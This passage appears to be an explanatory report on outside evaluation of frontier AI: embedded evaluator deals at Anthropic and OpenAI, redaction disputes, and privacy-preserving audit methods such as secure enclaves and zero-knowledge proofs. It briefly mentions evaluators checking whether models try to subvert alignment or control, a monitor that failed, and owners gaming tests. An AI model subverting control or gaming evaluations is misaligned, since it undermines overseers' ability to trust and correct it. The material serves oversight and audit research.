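Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the Accord commits companies to much less than Amodei and Altman had offered. It sets no level of access, so a company could arguably comply by giving an evaluator an API key for a week.

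Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but do not satisfy the promise.

OpenAI had signalled some of the limits early on, when it published its priorities for outside assessors ten days after Altman's promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises those priorities. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it manages an activity's risks adequately. They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff had followed the conditions. For tests of its safeguards, OpenAI proposed grey-box access. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

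### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research and Transluce are AI safety research groups, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do |
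| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people) | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control in training, tests or internal use, and whether this would be detectable | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw reasoning text; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
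| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, to follow | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | – | Model internals |

(Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. A dash marks a term left open here.)

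The scopes in OpenAI's agreements are narrow but not trivial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers four areas, from whether training rewards subversion to whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Within its chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This freedom is more useful than access to a long list of documents, because an evaluator who can only rerun the company's tests will tend to miss the same problems the company does.

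Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

The conditions attached to the access differ more than the access itself:

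| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None for its August–October assessment; free use of models | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Company approval of staff | – | – | Yes; OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Redaction right | Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but has no veto | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
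| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo can publish what they say only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Listed access includes no interviews |
| Recourse in a dispute | METR can say publicly whether a redaction is justified | Apollo can say publicly how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also report refused requests |

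Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce will give a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes directly to the committee. It has promised to publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's decisions on them, and will record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods among the common protocols for the pilots.

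METR's terms at Anthropic are looser. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has company laptops and office space. Anthropic can make METR remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself decides what falls within those categories, so how narrow they are depends on its interpretation. METR's main defence is its right to object publicly without revealing what it had to remove.

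Apollo's rule on staff conversations is harder to assess. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an offhand and perhaps mistaken remark published as a finding. It also means the public might never learn a fact that several employees know but nobody recorded.

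### Do OpenAI's terms meet its pledge?

Many safety researchers think outside assessors do not have enough access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

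Von Arx wants interviews because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Interviews would be most useful when an employee thinks management is ignoring a danger, but the approval list weakens them most in that case, because the employee has an obvious reason not to use a process that alerts management first. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, though he thinks people should be pleased that a company invited credible evaluators at all without being required to.

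Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

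The critics are right that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", even though it has every reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The lack of an industry standard is a real difficulty, as Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but it doesn't explain the gap, because Altman promised the access that OpenAI's employees have, and OpenAI knows what they can see.

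The pilots still have value, because access to unreleased checkpoints, raw reasoning text and monitoring records goes well beyond what evaluators used to get through an API. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

Anthropic's agreement comes closer to its pledge, but it also has critics. Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company because it was too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The terms Anthropic published in October don't resolve the last objection. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

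### Why the companies set limits

The companies' main reason is secrecy, which for Anthropic covers details of computing power and training as well as anything useful to malicious actors. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators on site may also accidentally overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of the review, and that they can pick up how engineers approach a problem, which they cannot be made to forget by contract.

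Legal exposure is another worry. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over the forensic report that a security consultant had written for it. An AI company that invites evaluators in might similarly create evidence for a future lawsuit. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a company that refuses them avoids this risk, so one that accepts them may be worse off. Assessments also take up staff time, although much of the preparation is similar to that for any new employee.

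Other industries manage similar problems while still letting inspectors in. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases, experts inspect source code on the owner's secured computers and cannot take copies away. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict enough rules might leak less than ordinary employees, who may be free to leave and immediately work for a competitor.

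That argument carries some weight against OpenAI's approval list. OpenAI already has the right to ask for confidential information to be removed before publication, so the list does little more to keep secrets out of reports. It mainly limits what the evaluators themselves find out. There may be good reasons to keep a few teams off limits, such as those working on unannounced products. But Charnock and colleagues recommend the opposite default, in which evaluators get whatever they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

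Employees cannot normally publish what they learn at work. Embedded evaluators with an employee's full access and the freedom to publish anything would have more power than anyone on the staff, and no company has offered that. It is therefore reasonable for a company to ask for some control over publication in exchange for deep access. In November, METR's work at Anthropic showed how extensive that control can be.

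### What redaction does to a finding

Between August 12 and October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The concern is that AI systems that help build their successors could speed up progress until no one can manage the risks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

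*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but it neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself.

In conclusions published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

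METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a summary of Anthropic's redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

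The effect varied across parts of the finding. Readers have quite a lot of evidence about the rate of progress. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

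A sceptic who used only what METR could publish would still reach a range much like METR's own. They would have to trust Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, but could at least dispute the method.

The cause of the acceleration is much harder to check. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR based its 80% figure partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders have little basis for preferring 80% to, say, 50%. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

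Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better reason than most for withholding details. If the danger is that AI development accelerates out of control, publishing ways to accelerate it could increase that danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

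Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The terms it announced in October for METR's embedded team give it a narrower right to redact, at least on paper. It is unclear whether those terms would have kept more of the evidence in the report, because a company could probably redact much of it under a category such as model architecture.

### When does access become evidence?

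An evaluator can have access to an AI system and still lack the evidence to prove anything to the public. In October, according to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, argued that evaluators also need expertise suited to the system, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, so an evaluator who tests only the model may misjudge the agent.

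METR's record shows that access can produce evidence, including some the company might not have wanted. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and METR also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was only just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

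Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison from the public report. The comparison mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review as well, but the published version still included the criticism.

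In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and how finely it divided the questions. In the November assessment, METR also treated informal Slack polls as very loose evidence. Staff had estimated in these polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

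Giving auditors access does not yet mean that the public gets evidence, though the companies may. METR's discovery in March was immediately useful to Anthropic, which could change the setting and see its monitor fail. OpenAI's board committee will be able to read everything Transluce finds. The public will get results only for models that OpenAI has released, but Apollo worries that internal-only models could do damage before anyone outside hears of them. If Transluce finds something alarming in an internal-only model, its agreement lets it tell the committee but not publish the result.

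Charnock and colleagues would narrow this gap with detailed public reports at least every quarter, a tightly defined right to redact, and a published reply from the company saying which recommendations it will follow. A second independent evaluator could also examine the same confidential material. If both evaluators agreed on what was speeding up Anthropic's research, readers would have better grounds to believe it, and Anthropic would not have to publish more than it did. Constantin reports that OpenAI instead plans to assign different parts of the work to different assessors according to their expertise, which would allow more to be examined but could leave each finding checked by only one outside assessor.

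## How can an auditor test a model that its owner will not hand over?

Outside auditors mostly test a model through its owner's API, without holding a copy. This protects the owner's model but not the auditor's questions, which pass through the owner's computers. An owner who keeps the questions can train the next model on them, and that model would then do well on the test without being any safer.

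Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. In their definition, each party has private information, P, and requires some information from the other, R. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

- P(owner) ∩ R(auditor), which is what the owner hides and the auditor needs
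- P(auditor) ∩ R(owner), which is what the auditor hides and the owner needs

The first overlap can include the weights, the architecture (the model's internal layout), the training data and the details of the safeguards. The second arises indirectly. The owner wants to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets carefully, and the easiest way to check is to watch what the auditor does, which reveals the test questions.

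Auditors have reasons to keep their tests secret besides the risk that a model will be trained on them. Leaked questions about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous. An owner who knows the scoring method can also game it. For example, if the auditor measures only the share of true cases that a classifier catches, the owner can make it flag nearly everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars used the steering wheel position, speed and other signals to recognise an emissions test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. Because of this risk, the makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept the fully private set away from company APIs.

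One argument against so much secrecy is that nobody can judge the quality of a test they cannot see. Another is that the owner may know best how to test its own model. After one early audit by METR (then called ARC), Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that owners could give auditors more information about the model instead, and that an accreditation body could vouch for the auditors' quality. This seems right for test questions but is less convincing for scoring methods, where a mistake can go uncorrected for years if outsiders never see the method.

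Six designs try to protect one side or both:

| Design | What the owner sees | What the auditor sees | Who trusts whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Questions and answers | Answers, plus any internal quantities the owner allows | The auditor trusts the owner not to keep the questions |
| Supervised room or company device | Potentially everything the auditor does | Whatever the owner puts on the machine | Each trusts the other's discretion |
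| Remote code | The auditor's code and its results | Mock data, then the approved results | The auditor trusts the owner to run the code on the real data |
| Secure enclave | The approved code, but not the questions | The results, and sometimes the architecture | Both trust the chip's maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The whole test | The result, a proof and the architecture | Both trust the cryptography |
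| Differential privacy | The auditor's questions, or the group under study | Noisy totals or artificial records | The auditor trusts the owner to report honestly |

### A research API

Structured access means letting outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to learn what such an interface should offer. They recommend a "research API", separate from the commercial one if security requires it. The owner would vet each researcher and open only the functions that the project needs. The researcher's requests would run on the owner's server, so the weights would stay there.

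Their list of functions goes well beyond what ordinary customers get:

- clear information about which model is answering, how large it is and how the owner trained it
- word probabilities, and control over how the model picks each word from them
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning
- "families" of models that differ in only one respect, such as size

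They left out any function for reading or changing the model's internals because the material was too sensitive and the methods too immature. People who study internals were also the hardest to serve. One interviewee said that for this work "you'd need everything", including full access to the code.

Since then, *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) has shown that an API can be much more flexible. A researcher writes an experiment as a graph of operations, such as reading one layer and changing an activation in another, and sends it to a server that holds the model. Many researchers share the same running copy, which keeps costs down. But the service runs open-weight models, so it doesn't need to keep the weights secret.

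Answering an auditor's queries can reveal enough about a closed model to help someone copy it. According to Bucknall and Trager, someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can fairly easily approximate its weights. Even with only the model's plain answers, a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate them. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about whether an interface could reveal a model's structure without revealing its numerical details. One thought some parts were well enough understood to probe in the abstract, while another thought any such tool would reveal the number and size of the model's components. Making an interface more flexible therefore makes it less secure, and the owner has to choose a balance for each auditor. Bucknall and Trager suggest tiers of access, with the most sensitive functions reserved for the most trusted researchers.

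None of this hides the auditor's questions from the developer. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what those customers send. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a developer had kept the promise.

### A supervised room or a company device

An auditor who needs more access than an interface allows can work where the model is held, in a room or on a laptop that the owner provides. The owner loads the agreed material and checks whatever the auditor takes out. METR's team at Anthropic works on company laptops, and European bank inspectors and patent experts have similar arrangements.

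This gives the auditor the widest choice of methods, but it is slow and hard to expand because each audit needs vetted people, a secure place and someone from the company to help. The owner has to rely on contracts to protect anything the auditor remembers.

The auditor's tests are more exposed than they would be through an API, since the owner controls the machine and could record every keystroke. Bucknall and colleagues object on these grounds to the safeguards that Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, all of which keep the model on the developer's servers. Such recording would do little harm to an auditor who writes new questions on the spot and never reuses them, but it could do a great deal to one whose benchmark took years to build or contains classified material.

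### Sending the code to the data

OpenMined, a non-profit, has built PySyft, open-source software that lets an auditor write a program for the owner to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with Dailymotion, a French video platform. The trial's organiser was the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand.

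1. Dailymotion loaded its real data onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the platform's algorithm had recommended it.
2. The company gave the researchers mock data with which to develop their code.
3. The researchers proposed a question, which was whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation.
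4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the answer and never saw the data.

They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner report that the arrangement avoided an extensive legal review, which often slows such studies.

The question and the data were real, but the answer depends on Dailymotion having supplied a complete and accurate dataset. Beers and Toner acknowledge this general problem and mention future checks to stop owners from deleting logs or swapping models. The owner also has to read the auditor's code carefully, because a program that is supposed to return an average could return someone's viewing history instead. Because the owner reads all the code, this design would not work for a secret test, such as one of whether a model can help someone build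 a weapon.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can hide the owner's and the auditor's material at the same time. It is a protected part of a processor that runs code both sides have agreed on. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's operator can't read the data inside. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software it is running, using a secret key that nobody can extract.

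Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around these two features and built a prototype:

1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, and creates an encryption key.
2. The chip signs a statement containing that key and a fingerprint of the software.
3. The owner and the auditor each check the signature, and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they reviewed.
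4. The owner encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
5. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
6. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The same fingerprint can later help users check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested.

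The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs language models, so it had to use an ordinary processor (CPU). To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues also stored each weight with less precision. They compared the results with the same compressed model outside an enclave, and with the uncompressed model on a GPU:

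| | CPU, in an enclave | CPU, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, their CPU enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They report an overall figure of 21.7 times, but that is for a CPU without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, since the enclave itself made the work only 2.2 times as expensive. They expect a finished version on GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, while OpenMined cites a performance loss of under 5% for the enclave on Nvidia's H100 chip. Computing cost is therefore unlikely to prevent an audit of a small or medium-sized model.

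The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Here their accuracy differed by more than seven percentage points on one test, though part of that gap came from other settings. An auditor who tests a compressed model is testing a slightly different system from the one the public uses.

Both parties have to trust the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken enclaves before, for example by interfering with a chip's memory or measuring side effects of its computation. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would let readers choose whose signature to trust, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the chips could expose the secrets. A single score also suits a standard test much better than an investigation, in which the auditor would want to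 read strange answers and ask follow-up questions.

### The enclave trials

In 2024 OpenMined tried out an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body. The trial used public stand-ins for a private model and private questions. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions came from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test in which Anthropic and AISI each set up a server with its "secret" asset and a made-up version of it. A researcher wrote the test code using the made-up versions, and both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The enclave, on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, received the model and the questions through an encrypted channel, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. Nvidia's and Microsoft's services checked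 the attestation. Anthropic could read the test code but not the questions. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which would be a problem with a commercial model.

Beers and Toner say that the evaluation ran in under two hours. Trask and colleagues report more exactly that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The transfer and computing time means little because the test used only five rows of the dataset. The total is more informative because the agreement took nearly all of it, even with everybody involved on the same call. Participants also found the security details hard to follow and wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser.

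How much did the rehearsal prove? Beers and Toner concluded that larger models would need a lot of engineering, but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". Trask and colleagues, who ran the trial, were more cautious. The largest models run on many GPUs at once, and the timing of the signals between those GPUs might reveal something about the model. They listed this as a problem that still needed research. (OpenMined names Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Beers and Toner worked, among PySyft's early funders and supporters.)

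Two trials with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) announced them on August 27 as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes both trials. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

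"Frontier-class" overstates what Flash-Lite was, a small, cheap model in an older generation of Google's range. But both sides supplied material they wanted to protect, which the 2024 trial had not required, and the owner's lawyers and security staff agreed to it. These trials are therefore much better evidence than the 2024 trial that the design is practical. They don't show that it works for a model spread across a large cluster, or for tests that involve fine-tuning or reading activations.

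*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the procedure. One party, the host, launches the enclave and pays for it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, both parties upload their material, and each reviews and approves the code before anything runs. The host's only extra power is to switch the enclave off. If the model's owner is the host, it could therefore stop an audit halfway, but it would not know how the model was performing. An auditor who can afford to be the host avoids this risk.

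Either party may black out part of its code before uploading it. This helps hide the model's architecture or the auditor's method, but makes the review less useful. An owner approves the code partly to make sure that the results contain scores and not pieces of the model, and it can't be certain of that if the relevant lines are hidden. Google DeepMind was also in a weak position to dispute a bad score because it couldn't see the responses behind it. A double-blind test therefore needs a way to settle disputes, such as a neutral expert whom both parties allow to read everything.

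### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, an owner can show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. No special hardware is needed. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used such proofs in a system called ZkAudit:

1. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to each training example. This is a short fingerprint that would expose any later change.
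2. The owner trains the model, using public random numbers to set the order of the examples, and produces proofs that each step followed from the one before.
3. The owner publishes the proofs and a commitment to the finished weights.
4. An auditor sends a question in the form of a function, for example one that checks whether any training image closely resembles a particular photograph.
5. The owner runs the function on the committed data or weights, and publishes the answer with a proof that it did so correctly.

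Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds. Producing one is slow because the owner has to turn every operation into equations that the checker can verify. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3, rounding down, the owner shows that 17 = 5 × 3 + r for some hidden r from 0 to 4. A neural network needs an enormous number of such equations. For a version of MobileNet, an image classifier small enough to run on a phone, proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision.

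| Audit | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system rank an item lower than it should? (to within 5 percentage points) | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | Film recommender | $10.59 |
| Does the training set contain copyrighted images, or too few from some group? | 1,020 flower pictures | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or training settings changed? | Film recommender | $8,456 |

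The first two costs follow from how many items the auditor has to sample. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used a standard bound that holds for any data:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2d²)

Here d is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the error exceeds d. With δ = 0.1, a margin of 5 points needs 600 samples and a margin of 1 point needs 14,979, about 25 times as many. The last audit takes a lot of computation because the owner has to train the model twice and prove both runs.

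Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is less than 0.1% of what a large American company pays on average for a financial audit, but the comparison isn't very meaningful because the recommender was tiny and a financial audit covers a whole company. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes proofs for language models with tens of billions of weights as requiring too much computation to be practical. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proofs of training are early prototypes, and newer systems such as Kaizen are designed to reduce the computation needed to combine the proofs of many training steps.

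ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether someone tampered with the data before the owner committed to it. It also doesn't protect the auditor's privacy, because the owner has to read the audit function to run it. Its advantage is that a sceptic can recheck the proof years later without trusting the owner, the auditor or a chip maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where this matters, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust hardware. Of the two, only an enclave is currently realistic for auditing a large language model.

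### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

All of these designs control who sees the inputs, but the results can also reveal confidential information. Suppose an auditor asks a lender how many applicants it rejected, and then how many it rejected other than one named person. Each total is harmless alone, but the difference between them reveals whether the lender rejected that person.

Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let M be the noisy procedure that answers questions. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible answers S,

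P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε protects people better. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no answer can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with a person's record as without it.

For a count, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, which gives it a standard deviation of √2/ε. If the auditor uses the whole budget of 0.5 on one question, the standard deviation is about 2.8. A true count of 412 rejections might come back as 410 or 415, which is accurate enough for nearly any purpose.

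Now suppose the auditor has ten questions. The budget has to cover all of them, because otherwise the auditor could repeat a question and average away the noise. Each question gets ε = 0.05, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 28. The auditor can still work with a count of 412 rejections. But if the count is 40, as it might be for a small minority group in one city, the noise is nearly as large as the answer. Audits for discrimination often concern groups of that size. A budget also discourages follow-up questions, because the auditor has to reserve part of it for them before seeing the first answers.

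Adding the noise takes almost no computation, but the auditor has to trust the owner to start from the true count and add only the promised noise. A lender who subtracted ten from every count in the second case would be hard to catch.

### One release instead of many questions

An owner can also spend the whole budget once, on a dataset that the auditor may then study freely. Further analysis of a differentially private release can't weaken the guarantee. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, propose this for fairness audits:

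1. The auditor tells the company how many records it wants and which group it is concerned about.
2. The company runs its model on some of its own internal data.
3. It chooses a way to protect the results, either by randomly altering the records or by fitting a generator that produces artificial ones.
4. It creates the protected records.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the fairness measures.

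The simplest way to alter records is to keep each value with a certain probability and otherwise replace it with another. For a yes-or-no value, the probability of keeping it is p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1), or about 62% at ε = 0.5. If 40% of the true values are "yes", about 47.5% of the released ones will be. An auditor who knows p can work backwards from 47.5% to 40% without learning whether any particular record is true. The other two methods in the study, MST and AIM, measure how small sets of attributes vary together, add noise to those measurements, and generate artificial records that fit the noisy measurements.

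The main benefit for the auditor is a realistic population. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The true gap between men and women in its predictions was 0.01. They then estimated the gap as an outside auditor might, using data on people from another state. The estimates were off by about 0.13 on average, and data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion. More queries would not have helped, because the people in them came from a different population.

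Estimates based on the company's own records came close to the true value even with a modest sample. The black-box audit in these tests converged more slowly, and to a wrong value. However, it was a weaker audit than a competent auditor would run, because it used imaginary applicants whose attributes were each chosen at random, without regard to which combinations are common.

The privacy protection was also weak. The main tests used ε = 10, which makes e^ε about 22,000, so the formal guarantee rules out very little. Textbook values of ε range from 0.01 to about 1, although Apple has reported using 4 or 8. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues lowered ε, the estimates became less accurate, and on the census data MST and AIM gave unstable results at intermediate values. The study shows that one release can support a good fairness audit, but it does not yet show that the same release can also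 protect people well.

P2NIA is also easy to cheat. The auditor never queries the model, and the company makes the records itself, so a company with a biased model could generate artificial applicants whom the model appears to treat fairly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the company cooperates. If the company might cheat, the auditor would need separate evidence that the records came from the real model, perhaps by having the company generate them inside an enclave.

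### The right to refuse

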